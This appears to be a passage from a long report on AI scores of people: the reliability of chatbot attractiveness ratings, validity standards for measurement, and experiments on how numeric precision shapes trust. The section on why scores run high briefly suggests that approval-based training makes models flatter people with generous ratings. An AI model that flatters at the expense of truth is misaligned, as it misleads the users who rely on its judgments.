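Before the main study, Grandas and colleagues ran a pilot to see how repeatable each model's ratings were. The reliability of a single run was 0.79 for Claude and GPT, 0.70 for Gemini and 0.32 for Grok. They wanted averages with a reliability of at least 0.95. The formula that gives the reliability of a panel's average rating, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, also works for repeated runs of one model. Rearranged to give the number of runs, it reads:

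number of runs = target × (1 − *r*) ÷ (*r* × (1 − target))

where *r* is the reliability of one run. With a target of 0.95, this simplifies to 19 × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. For Grok, 19 × 0.68 ÷ 0.32 is 40.4, so it needed 41 runs. Gemini needed 8.1, which rounds up to 9. Claude and GPT needed 5.05 and so just missed the target with five runs.

To convert reliability into points on the scale, we need the standard deviation of single ratings. Grandas and colleagues report a standard deviation for each model but don't say whether it describes single ratings or each face's average over many runs. Grok's is the largest, at 0.87, yet they write that Grok used the narrowest range. Both can be true if 0.87 describes single ratings, because much of Grok's spread would then be noise that averaging removes. The four models' combined scores have a smaller spread, 0.55, which also fits this reading better.

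For Grok, the standard error of one rating is then 0.87 × √(1 − 0.32), or about 0.72 points. The other models' figures follow in the same way:

| Model | Average rating | Reliability of one run | Runs needed | Standard error of one rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.41 | 0.79 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Claude | 4.53 | 0.79 | 6 | 0.30 |
| Gemini | 4.69 | 0.70 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Grok | 5.21 | 0.32 | 41 | 0.72 |

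These standard errors are approximate because the reliabilities come from the pilot and the standard deviations from the main study. If the reported standard deviations describe averages, the errors would be larger, about 1.2 points for Grok. Even with the smaller error, a single score of 5 from Grok is consistent with a long-run average anywhere from about 3.6 to 6.4.

Averaging repeated runs can reduce this variation. Over 41 runs, Grok's standard error shrinks from 0.72 to 0.72 ÷ √41, or about 0.11 points. A developer could do this out of users' sight and show them a score with a decimal that hardly changes from day to day. But Grok's average for the portraits would still be 5.21, compared with 3.02 for people. Even if GPT, which gave the lowest scores of the four, were perfectly repeatable, it would still overestimate people's ratings by 1.4 points.

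Models that rated written descriptions were also reliable but differed in how generous they were. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) had 34 models rate how likeable 12 fictional students were, three times each. The average reliability was 0.965, helped by profiles that the researchers had designed to range from warm to contemptuous. Yet the models' average ratings ran from 3.87 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale. A user who asked one of these models three times would see steady answers but have no way of knowing whether the model was lenient.

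### Why the scores run high

Flattery is an obvious possible explanation for high scores. Companies train chatbots partly on people's approval of their answers, which can teach a model to be agreeable at the expense of the truth. Grandas and colleagues think this may have led the models to rate faces generously. They cite studies in which models gave socially desirable answers to personality questionnaires and never gave a research paper the lowest score. But they didn't test the idea, and their prompt asked about "this face" without saying whose it was, so flattery would explain the result only if it extended to strangers. A simple test would be to submit the same photos with "rate my face" and "rate this stranger's face".

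Models may also avoid low scores because of safety training. In pilot tests, some refused to rate faces until the researchers instructed them to respond only with a number. The reason given in one refusal was that such ratings can be harmful. The same training might discourage a 1 or a 2 even when a model does answer. In the main study, no model gave any face a 1. Grandas and colleagues call this explanation speculative too, since they didn't examine the companies' safety systems.

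Another possibility is that models avoid both ends of a scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that three models scoring clinical material gave scores that were too high for the worst cases and too low for the best. People rate the faces at 3.02 on average, so a pull towards the middle would raise the models' averages. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because all four models averaged above 4, the middle of the scale.

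The quality of the photographs may also matter. The portraits are sharp and evenly lit, while the images that models learn from include many bad snapshots, so the portraits may look good by comparison. Nobody has tested this either, but researchers could start by having models rate the same people in both kinds of photo.

Language models don't inflate every score they give. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) describes research in which models consistently marked essays too low. Mahmud and colleagues compared models with 198 people and found that the models rated likeable characters higher than the people did and unlikeable characters lower.

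Instructions can probably override a model's tendency to score people generously. Looksmaxxing GPT ran on ChatGPT, yet it rated a man 2.5 to 3.0. White doesn't report a score from ordinary ChatGPT for the same photo, so there is no comparison to show that the instructions lowered the rating. But the case does show that a chatbot built on a mainstream model can give harsh scores, so users can't correct for generosity by subtracting a point or two from every score.

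### From looks to character

A chatbot will also judge character from a photo. Kramer found that ChatGPT judged more attractive faces to be more intelligent, sociable and confident, as people do. Dolan reports that it chose the more attractive face for at least one of these traits in 92.5% of comparisons. Choosing at random for each of the three traits would produce the same result 87.5% of the time, so the finding is weaker than it sounds.

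In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) showed four models pairs of computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had altered to look more or less competent. In 88% of trials, GPT-4o picked the face that people tend to find more competent, and GPT-5 did so in 94%. When asked whom to hire as a university president, which startup founder to back or who should manage a retirement portfolio, GPT-5 chose the more competent-looking face in 97% of trials.

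The models probably hadn't just memorised labels for these faces, because GPT-4o couldn't identify the images or their source. When shown pairs of rhesus macaques, it also judged the monkey that people had rated as nicer to be the more trustworthy one 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It had apparently learned which features people associate with a trustworthy face and applied them to another species.

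Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate some of the altered faces for competence on a nine-point scale, 50 times per face. The degree of alteration accounted for 81% of the variation in its ratings, compared with 3.6% in people's ratings of the same faces. The gap is partly due to the human ratings coming from many people with different tastes, while GPT-4o's ratings all came from one model. The researchers call the figures demonstrations rather than precise comparisons.

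Chance differences between runs can account for at most the remaining 19%. GPT-4o's competence scores for these faces were therefore fairly repeatable, but they mostly followed a facial feature that, according to Lehr and colleagues' summary of earlier research, reveals little or nothing about a person's character.

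## Which scores about people rest on a valid measurement?

GPT-4o's competence ratings of faces were highly repeatable, but a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. The usual reference in the United States for what else a score needs is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, last revised in 2014 by three American associations of psychologists, education researchers and measurement specialists. Under the Standards, a test's developer has to gather evidence for each interpretation and each use of its scores, because no test is valid or invalid in itself.

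*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied this approach to computer systems that rate people, such as software that scores teachers or predicts reoffending. For AI scores, its scheme and the Standards amount to five tests. The research below concerns the scores, not how users react to precise numbers, automated advice or verdicts about themselves.

### What a score has to pass

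The developer must first state the construct, which is the quality the score is meant to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend narrowing a broad idea to an explicit definition before building anything to measure it. "Confidence", for instance, could mean how sure of themselves people feel, how they behave in meetings or how they come across to strangers. If an app gives someone 72 for confidence without choosing one of these, nobody can check whether the score is right.

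The score must also stay about the same when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience. A model based on pupils' test results gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

The score must also agree with an independent criterion, meaning other good evidence about the same attribute. Agreement with a similar system is weak evidence because both systems may make the same mistake. For example, two models that treat arrests as a record of crimes will tend to agree about who is likely to reoffend, and both will miss crimes that never led to an arrest. Two chatbots that give a user the same IQ may likewise both be wrong.

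Evidence that a score is valid has to come from the kind of people the system will score. As Wallach and colleagues point out, a measure that works in one setting may fail in another, so developers have to check it again for each new setting.

Finally, there must be evidence that a score suits its use. Jacobs and Wallach discuss US healthcare software that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. This was a poor way to find the people who most needed help, because Black patients often had less access to care and so cost less than equally ill white patients. In one system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

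Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. The six cases below run roughly from the best supported to the least.

### A depression questionnaire

People filling out the PHQ-9 report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine symptoms, such as low mood and poor sleep. Each answer scores 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. The symptoms come from the diagnostic criteria for major depression, so it is clear what the score is meant to measure.

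Kurt Kroenke, Robert Spitzer and Janet Williams tested the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, on 6,000 patients and published the results in 2001. When patients answered it again by telephone within 48 hours, their two total scores correlated at 0.84. Mental health professionals also interviewed 580 patients to determine who had major depression. Of the patients with major depression, 88% had scored 10 or more on the questionnaire, and 88% of those without it had scored lower. In 2019 Brooke Levis, Andrea Benedetti and Brett Thombs pooled 58 studies and found that these figures were 88% and 85% where researchers had used semi-structured interviews.

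Researchers have also tested it on different groups. Laura Richardson and colleagues found that a cutoff of 11 worked best for American teenagers.

Even so, a high score is a reason for a proper interview and can't replace one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have major depression. The questionnaire would correctly flag 88% of them, or 88 people, and wrongly flag 15% of the other 900, or 135 people. Only 39% of the people flagged would have the condition.

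A reliability of 0.84 also leaves a wide margin of error around each total. If totals in a clinic have a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of measurement is 2 points. A patient who scores 11 could plausibly have a true score anywhere from 7 to 15, a range that spans the cutoff. The PHQ-9 gives only whole numbers, and clinicians usually read them in bands about five points wide. A face app that shows a score of 6.3 implies more precision than the PHQ-9, with far less evidence.

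### Age from a face

Age is easy to define, and an estimate of it can be checked against a birth certificate. The evidence is more mixed on whether age estimates are repeatable and how well they work for different groups.

NIST last updated its results on 29 July 2026, according to *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026). In the August 2025 tables by Hanaoka and colleagues, one of the best algorithms, from the company Regula, had an average error of 2.2 years for people aged 18 to 24 in immigration-office portraits. Half its estimates were within 1.7 years of the true age.

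The average does not show the large differences between groups. Hanaoka and colleagues measured how often algorithms judged 17-year-old men to be 25 or older. For an older algorithm from the company Neurotechnology, the rate was 6% for men born in Eastern Europe and 84% for men born in West Africa. Regula's rates for the same two groups were 0% and 3%. The claim that AI can estimate age from a face is therefore true for some products and faces and badly misleading for others. Singal (2026) adds in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* that the ranking of algorithms also changes with image resolution and the weight given to each age.

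Whether an error of two or three years matters depends on how the age estimate is used. Websites and shops that must keep out under-18s often set a higher "challenge age", such as 25, and ask anyone who looks younger for other proof of age. With one algorithm from the company Yoti, raising the challenge age from 25 to 31 cut the weighted share of minors who got through from 2.9% to 0.3%, but raised the share of adults who needed another check from 8.2% to 19.9%. Biometric Update reported that in the May 2026 results, the lowest share of minors who passed with a challenge age of 25 was 1.7%. Several algorithms had done better than that in 2025, so the figures for the two years are probably based on different mixes of ages or photographs.

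A challenge age of 25 for a legal limit of 18 allows a seven-year margin for error in the estimated age, while a consumer app that shows the same kind of estimate as "23.4" allows none.

### Emotion from a face

Emotion-recognition software usually sorts facial expressions into categories such as happiness, anger and fear. A result of "83% happy" typically means the program gives the label "happy" a probability of 0.83, but users could easily take it as a measure of how happy the person is.

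The main scientific objection is that facial expressions don't match feelings closely enough. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that they express the same emotion in many ways and make the same face for many reasons. Adults scowled only about 30% of the time when they were angry.

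*Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing* (Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues, 2024) quotes Barrett as saying that companies "can detect a scowl, but that's not the same thing as detecting anger". Suppose someone is angry 5% of the time and scowls in 30% of angry moments and 5% of other moments, such as when concentrating or squinting. (Both 5% figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 moments, 50 would be angry and produce 15 scowls, while the other 950 would produce about 48. Even if the software detected every scowl perfectly, only 24% of the scowls would indicate anger.

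Later work partly supports both sides. In 2021 Alan Cowen and colleagues analysed 6 million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. This is evidence against the idea that expressions are arbitrary. But the researchers classified the situation in each video, such as a wedding or a fireworks display, and didn't know what the people in it felt.

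The software does worse when its predictions are compared with what people say they feel. Howell and colleagues cite a workplace study by Kaur and colleagues in which predictions matched employees' own reports less than 60% of the time. People misjudge or hide their moods, but their reports are still closer to what they feel than a stranger's label for a photograph. Howell and colleagues also cite an audit in which such software rated Black faces as angrier than white ones, so there is also a problem when the software is tested on different groups.

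Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. In the Act's preamble, lawmakers expressed serious concerns about the scientific basis of such systems, citing "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett and her colleagues had listed the same three shortcomings.

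The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover software that judges an employee's mood from the text of emails. Outside work and education, the Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it, so the ban doesn't stop a phone app from scoring its owner's mood at home. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

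### Personality from a CV

Personality scores can at least be checked against established questionnaires. The best known of these measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Some companies sell software that estimates such traits from a job applicant's CV or online profile, without giving the applicant a questionnaire.

In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested two of these products, Humantic AI and Crystal, with material from 94 graduate students in technical subjects. They checked only whether the scores stayed the same when nothing relevant to the job had changed, not whether the scores were right.

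Crystal gave identical scores when the researchers resubmitted the same file, both immediately and a month later, so a company that ran only this test would have called it perfectly reliable. But when the researchers submitted the same CVs as PDFs and as plain text, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.82 for dominance and 0.83 for influence. With the PDF, two applicants' steadiness scores rose from around 30 to around 60, while two others' roughly halved. The typical applicant's steadiness score was 22 or 23 in every run, so checking group averages would not have revealed the problem.

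The products did even worse when the researchers swapped a CV for the same person's LinkedIn profile. For Crystal, correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. Humantic AI's scores were stable across file formats but changed drastically when a LinkedIn address was added to a CV. It seemed to pull information from the linked profile, and in one case it tied an applicant's profile to the email address of someone the applicant had listed as a reference.

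Rhea and colleagues cite a textbook standard that a test used for decisions about individuals needs a reliability of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95. The PHQ-9's 0.84 also falls short of this. Its shortfall is easier to defend because patients answered the questions again on a different day and a clinician follows up a high score, whereas Crystal scored the same text twice.

The audit ran from late 2020 to September 2021, so both products may have changed since. It also covered only one kind of applicant. Still, scores that depend on the file format can't be a sound basis for rejecting someone. Some of the traits came from a scheme called DiSC, whose publisher warns employers not to use it to screen job applicants, so those scores are also unsuited to this use.

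### Personality from a face, and what a correlation of 0.2 means

Some evidence suggests that photographs carry information about personality. In a 2020 study, Alexander Kachur, Evgeny Osin and colleagues trained neural networks on photographs of about 12,000 volunteers who had filled in a Big Five questionnaire. For people who weren't in the training data, the networks' predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the questionnaire results. Marius Guenzel and colleagues later estimated personality from photographs of about 96,000 MBA graduates and found that the estimates helped predict pay and career progress.

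The second result doesn't show that the estimates measure personality, because a score could also predict salary if employers favour people with certain faces. The first result is more direct evidence, although the networks may have picked up on grooming, age or the choice of photograph. But suppose the signal is real and the correlation is 0.2.

In a study of 10,000 people, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation above 0.02, so researchers could be confident that they had found something. What this tells us about one person follows from two standard formulas:

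best estimate = average + *r* × (how far the face score is above average)

typical error = standard deviation × √(1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation and both scores use the same scale. Take an extraversion scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A woman uploads a selfie, and the network's score for her is 60, higher than for 84% of people. The best estimate of her extraversion is 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 52, which is higher than for only 58% of people. An app that displays 60 has exaggerated the result fivefold before anyone considers the margin of error.

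The typical error is 10 × √(1 − 0.04), or 9.8 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% range for her extraversion runs from about 33 to 71. Without the photo, the best guess would be 50, with a range from about 30 to 70. The selfie moves the guess by 2 points and narrows the range by 2%.

Higher correlations help less than one might expect:

| Correlation | 95% range around the estimate | Chance of correctly guessing which of two people scores higher |
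|---|---|---|
| 0 | ± 19.6 points | 50% |
| 0.2 | ± 19.2 points | 56% |
| 0.5 | ± 17.0 points | 67% |
| 0.9 | ± 8.5 points | 86% |

The correlation would have to exceed 0.999 for the range to shrink to half a point either way, which would make whole numbers on this scale meaningful.

The questionnaire is imperfect too, so the network may be slightly better than it looks. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, the correlation between the network's scores and people's true extraversion would be 0.2 ÷ √0.8, or about 0.22.

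A correlation of 0.2 can still be useful to someone who deals with thousands of people and can tolerate being wrong about individuals. If an advertiser picked the 10% of people with the highest face scores, their extraversion would average about 53.5 instead of 50. Targeting them might slightly increase sales of festival tickets, but the scores wouldn't justify telling any one of them how extraverted they are.

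### Intelligence from a chat

A chatbot's guess that a user's IQ is 127 has a clear construct, since IQ tests define it, and the guess may be repeatable. But repeating it wouldn't reveal an error the model can make every time, such as overestimating the IQ of everyone who writes long sentences. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's scheme to language models used as judges, calls this systematic error.

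A guess about someone's ability based on a chat would be especially doubtful if they were writing in a second language. Vocabulary and grammar are probably the best clues to ability in a chat, but they also depend on schooling, fluency and whether the user is typing on a phone. Any study that checks such guesses against proper tests would therefore need users from varied backgrounds.

In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted people's intelligence test scores from a different kind of data, their Facebook likes. The predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.39. IQ has a standard deviation of 15, so the typical error at that correlation would be 13.8 points. Even if a chatbot's guesses did as well and the developer had corrected them for exaggeration, the 95% range around 127 would run from about 100, which is average, to 154, which almost nobody reaches.

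## Do people trust a number more when it is more precise?

A chatbot guessing a user's IQ could write "well above average", "about 130" or "127". Moving from the first to the second replaces words with a number, and moving from the second to the third replaces a round number with a finer one. Both changes make the guess look more scientific, but experiments suggest that they work in different ways.

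Participants in these experiments judged hotels, job candidates, repair times, prices and strangers' guesses, but were never scored themselves. The results are therefore evidence about how people respond to precision in numbers, and in a few cases to automated advice, but not about how they react to judgments of themselves.

### Numbers instead of words

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) ran 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 people. In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between an expensive hotel with a high rating and a cheap one with a lower rating. Half of them saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars. The expensive hotel was chosen by 51.6% of people who saw the ratings as numbers and 33.0% of those who saw the prices as numbers.

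In another experiment, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance through the company (95% versus 80%), and the other was more likely to stay (90% versus 70%). Some participants saw phrases such as "almost certain" instead of the percentages, with a key showing the percentage each phrase stood for.

| What participants saw as a number | Share who promoted the engineer more likely to advance |
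|---|---|
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Neither | 32.7% |
| Both | 27.9% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

The difference in preferences between when neither quality had a number and when both did is small enough to be chance. Preferences shifted clearly only when one quality had a number and the other didn't, and they shifted towards whoever did better on the numbered quality. Chang and colleagues call this *quantification fixation*.

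Favoring information because it is shown as a number can cost people money. In a third experiment, participants hired a stranger and earned a bonus for each trivia question the stranger answered correctly. They saw the candidates' scores in a maths game and an angles game, one shown as a number and the other as a bar. The maths scores better predicted trivia performance. Participants who saw the angles scores as numbers earned 6% less than those who saw the maths scores as numbers.

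The researchers' main explanation is that numbers are easier to compare than words. It is easy to subtract 80 from 95 but hard to say how far "almost certain" is from "a very good chance". To test this, they varied how hard the numbers were to compare and asked people to choose between two park proposals, one that benefited the community more and one that was more efficient. When the scores were simple, such as 75/100 and 25/100, showing the benefit rather than the efficiency as a number raised support for the more beneficial park from 75.0% to 84.1%. When the scores were the equivalent fractions 51/68 and 23/92, the same switch lowered support from 78.4% to 72.7%.

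Experiments by Chang and colleagues show that people give numbers more weight than words, but fine precision doesn't seem to drive the effect. It appeared when students' grades were ranges such as 93–97% instead of letters, and a restaurant price of "$25 to $45" worked as well as "$35". Chang and colleagues leave open whether people find numbers more trustworthy than words. People could give numbers more weight without trusting them more.

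Suppose the 15-year-old boy with a face score of 6.3 compares himself with a classmate who got a 7.1. He can easily see that he is 0.8 behind, but if his friends call him funny and the classmate loyal, he can't calculate a difference between those traits. He may then give looks more weight than he would have without the app. Rounding the scores to 6 and 7 wouldn't help, since whole numbers are at least as easy to compare. This is an inference from experiments in which people chose between hotels or job candidates and didn't have to live with the result.

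### A finer number instead of a round one

The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments from 2014 by Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer on how people judge advisers who give more precise numbers. In the first, volunteers read answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. Some answers were rounded to a whole number (21 miles) and others were more exact (20.85 miles). The volunteers judged the people who gave more exact answers to be more confident.

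The second experiment was a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which players guess what things cost. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 paid participants saw price guesses from audience members, such as "$60" or "$63", and chose which members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given more exact prices.

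The geography experiment is weak evidence about trust by itself, because people can seem confident without being believed. The game comes closer to measuring reliance, because players picked people whose advice they would then use. It also resembles a face score in one respect, since $63 is more precise than $60 by one digit, just as 6.3 is more precise than 6.

### Why digits suggest knowledge

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating. A cooperative speaker is relevant and clear, gives as much detail as the listener needs and no more, and says only what they have grounds to believe. A listener can therefore learn something from how precisely a number is stated. If a friend says "63 dollars" when "about 60" would have been easier, she presumably knows the price.

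Listeners assume that a number has an unstated margin of error, and that the margin is smaller when the number is more precise. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, give the example of a friend driving over from another city. If she is half an hour late, nobody is surprised if she said she would arrive in 2 hours, but her hosts start to wonder what has happened if she said 115 minutes.

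In one study, 90 students read how long a construction project would take and circled the earliest and latest likely finishing dates on a calendar. The two dates were 140 days apart for students who read "1 year", 105 days apart for "12 months" and 84 days apart for "52 weeks". The three estimates describe nearly the same length of time, but the range of likely dates was 40% narrower for "52 weeks" than for "1 year".

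The margin people assume also affects their choices. In another experiment, 84 people imagined renting a GPS device for a 90-minute hike through difficult terrain, choosing between a cheaper one whose battery lasted up to 2 hours and a more expensive one that lasted up to 3. When the descriptions gave battery life in hours, 26% chose the cheaper device, compared with 57% when they gave it in minutes. Apparently, people thought a battery described as lasting up to "120 minutes" was less likely to fall far short of that time than one described as lasting up to "2 hours".

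Those experiments changed the unit of time, whereas Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, changed the digits. They told participants that the basketball player LeBron James ranked fifth in a league table for shooting accuracy and had made either 50% or 50.2% of his shots. Participants then guessed the figure for the player ranked eighth. The average guess was 41.0% among those who had read "50%" and 47.3% among those who had read "50.2%". The extra 0.2 percentage points can't justify a six-point difference, but if someone reports tenths, the players near the top are probably close together.

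The extra digit made no reliable difference when the question was about the player ranked 108th. Participants still used James's figure, since they guessed much lower than people who hadn't seen it, but they ignored its decimal. Tenths matter mainly when comparing players who are close together in a ranking.

A face app that displays a score of 6.3 implies that tenths of a point are a sensible unit for comparing faces. A user who accepts this may conclude that a friend with a 6.5 is a little better-looking, but the score almost certainly can't support that distinction.

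Katzir and Ariel, in *Don't overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, dispute the view that listeners treat round numbers as approximate. The construction experiment suggests that people do interpret "1 year" more loosely than "52 weeks". But if Katzir and Ariel are right about many everyday uses, a user who sees "6" may read it as exactly 6, and an app that only drops the decimal would convey little about its margin of error.

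### Suspicious and expert audiences

If precise numbers persuade people because listeners assume the speaker is knowledgeable and honest, they should stop persuading when either assumption fails. The 2012 experiments by Zhang and Schwarz support this. Participants read that a carmaker would launch a new model in "2 years" or "104 weeks", and estimated how long any delay would be. When the news came from the company's chief research officer, participants expected a delay of 17.6 months after reading "2 years" and 9.6 months after reading "104 weeks". When the news was a rumour from a fan website, the unit made no reliable difference. The evidence that the source changed the effect was borderline for the predicted delays, but stronger when participants rated how likely the car was to arrive on time.

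In a similar experiment about a power cut, the effect of precision depended on an electricity company's reputation for honesty. The company promised to restore power within "4 days" or "96 hours". Participants who had read that it was on a list of trustworthy firms put the chance of power returning on the last day at 26% after "4 days" and 49% after "96 hours". Among those who had read that it repeatedly falsified its financial reports, the wording had no detectable effect. The experiment had only 65 participants across its four versions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

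In those two experiments, doubt about the source removed the benefit of precision but did not clearly make precision a disadvantage. With experts, too much precision can be a disadvantage. In 2016 David Loschelder, Malte Friese, Michael Schaerer and Adam Galinsky reported five experiments on opening offers in negotiations, with 1,320 experts and amateurs in fields such as property and jewellery. Amateurs gave more weight to an opening price the more precise it was. Experts did too, but only up to a point. Further digits then backfired because the experts took them as a sign that the other side was incompetent.

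The backlash disappeared when the negotiators gave reasons that made them look competent. This may apply to face apps, because a list of 30 facial measurements under a score looks like a reason for its decimal, even if the measurements don't support it. Most users of these apps are also amateurs at psychological measurement, so they are probably less likely than a specialist to find a decimal suspicious.

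*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* mentions that a numerical forecast may seem more expert than a verbal one, unless people think the precision is unwarranted. To judge that, they need some idea of how the forecaster got the number, and an app's users usually don't have one.

### When a machine supplies the digits

Grice's account was about speakers, and people may not extend it to software. Zhang and Schwarz tested this in 2013 by asking 112 people to estimate what shops pay for a DVD drive that sells for either $30 or $29.75. When the price came from a major retailer, participants guessed that the shop's cost was $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. When a computer program appeared to look up the price, the gaps were $7.60 for the round price and $8.10 for the precise one, and precision made no difference.

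The researchers conclude that people don't expect a program to follow the rules of conversation. If that were true of AI in general, the decimal in a face score would do little harm. But the two versions of the experiment differed in more than the source, because the retailer quoted its own price while the program reported an average over three shops. Averages usually aren't round numbers, so $29.75 would be unremarkable even if a person had calculated it. The groups were also small, and the evidence for a difference between retailer and program was only moderately strong.

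*When do you trust AI?* (Kim, Giroux and Lee, 2021) later reported five studies of how consumers respond to information and product recommendations from AI. In contrast to the earlier findings, precise numbers led to better evaluations and stronger intentions to act on the information than imprecise ones did. In three of the studies, a statistical analysis suggested that precision had these effects by increasing trust.

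A mediation analysis checks whether trust rises with precision and whether evaluations rise with trust. The pattern fits the theory, but some other impression, such as that the AI is sophisticated, could have raised both trust and evaluations. People's stated intentions also may not match what they do.

At least two explanations could reconcile the two sets of results. The 2013 program fetched prices, so it was more like a calculator than an adviser. When an AI recommends things, people may wonder whether it knows what it is talking about and take precise digits as a sign that it does. People could also respond to a machine's digits for reasons unrelated to conversation, perhaps because they associate decimals with careful calculation. To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to give people the same precise and round numbers from a human adviser, a chatbot and a plain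 calculator.

Kim, Giroux and Lee also found that the effect of precision depended on how accurate the AI's information was and on the quality of the recommended products. Someone given a face score of 6.3 can't judge its accuracy because there is no correct score to compare it with.

The kind of product may matter too. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *To be precise (imprecise) in utilitarian (hedonic) contexts*, match precise AI recommendations to practical purchases and imprecise ones to purchases for pleasure. A rating of someone's face is hard to place in either category because a user may treat it as fun or as a diagnosis, and the same decimal could affect trust differently in each case.

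Precision may also have a drawback. *When Precision Backfires* (2026) examines how precise prices from an AI travel agent affect tourists' suspicion that they are paying more than other customers, and whether this depends on their general trust in AI's competence. An exact price could plausibly arouse that suspicion by looking as if it was calculated for one particular buyer. That impression would hurt a travel company, but it might help a face app, because people who upload a selfie want a result about them and could find a number more convincing if it looks individually calculated.

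A second recent study, Su's University of Washington student thesis *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, tested concise wording rather than numerical precision. Su compared two styles of chatbot reply to a fictional woman called Anna, who had received a security alert or was wondering about wearing a mask. The "precise" reply was a short, orderly list of steps, and the "supportive" reply added sympathy and questions to similar steps.

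The 227 participants trusted the precise chatbot's competence more, by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. A gap that large would occur about 8% of the time even if style made no difference. Participants who trusted the chatbot's competence more also said they would be more likely to follow its advice. This fits the idea that trust leads to reliance, but Su didn't measure whether anyone followed the advice.

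### What round numbers are good for

Extra digits also make numbers harder to remember. Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022), in *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, gave 1,047 people short news stories containing either exact numbers, such as 41,282 applicants to the University of California, or round ones, such as 40,000. The participants then tried to recall the numbers, and the researchers counted an answer as right if it was within 10% of the exact figure, even for people who had seen only the round one.

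Readers of round numbers still got more answers within the limit, 68% compared with 49% for readers of exact numbers. The gap widened when participants had to calculate something from memory, such as the percentage of applicants who got a place. Then 60% of answers were within the limit for round numbers, compared with 27% for exact ones.

This experiment measured memory and estimation. Its result is compatible with the finding that people trust precise advisers more, since a reader can be impressed by 41,282 and forget it a minute later. The result applies better to long numbers than to a number like 6.3, which is easy to remember. People might also have trouble remembering PSL's long list of metrics, although that would need testing too.

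Coarser information can also improve decisions. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 150 lending professionals decide whether to approve loans, with a small bonus for each correct decision. Some saw an AI's score for the applicant as a percentage, while others saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold. With a threshold of 50%, which the researchers' theory had picked in advance, the professionals were right 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the percentage, and about 7% faster.

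This is the only one of these experiments in which people acted on an AI's score of a person, though the person was a loan applicant. The professionals knew nothing useful about the applicants that the AI's score didn't already reflect, so the best they could do was follow it. The coarse signal probably helped by getting them to follow it more closely, so removing digits can increase reliance as well as reduce it. If the score had been as baseless as an IQ guessed from a chat, following it more closely would have been a mistake, so this result doesn't justify replacing every decimal with a simple verdict.

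### Is it reasonable to trust digits?

It is mildly reasonable to infer that a person who gives a more precise number knows more. Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, showed 40 people a series of facts, each containing a four-digit number that didn't end in zero, and then tested them on half of the facts. Participants rounded about half of their answers, apparently to signal doubt. Within each person's answers, precision had an average correlation of 0.42 with how confident the person felt and 0.22 with how accurate the answer was. A listener who prefers the more exact answer will therefore be right only slightly more often than by chance.

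Seven of the 40 people never rounded, and their answers were off by 23.3% on average, compared with 12.6% for everyone else. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the researchers noticed a similar group in earlier tests, where some people who were unsure seemed to type neighbouring keys, such as "123". Nobody could have told from a single answer that these people's final digits were meaningless.

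People sometimes change a number to make it look more precise. Nguyen and colleagues recount that surveyors once measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet but reported 29,002 so that nobody would think they had rounded it.

How much a listener can learn from an exact answer depends on how often people give one when they don't know. In odds, the rule is:

odds of knowing after an exact answer = odds before × (chance of an exact answer from someone who knows ÷ chance of one from someone who doesn't)

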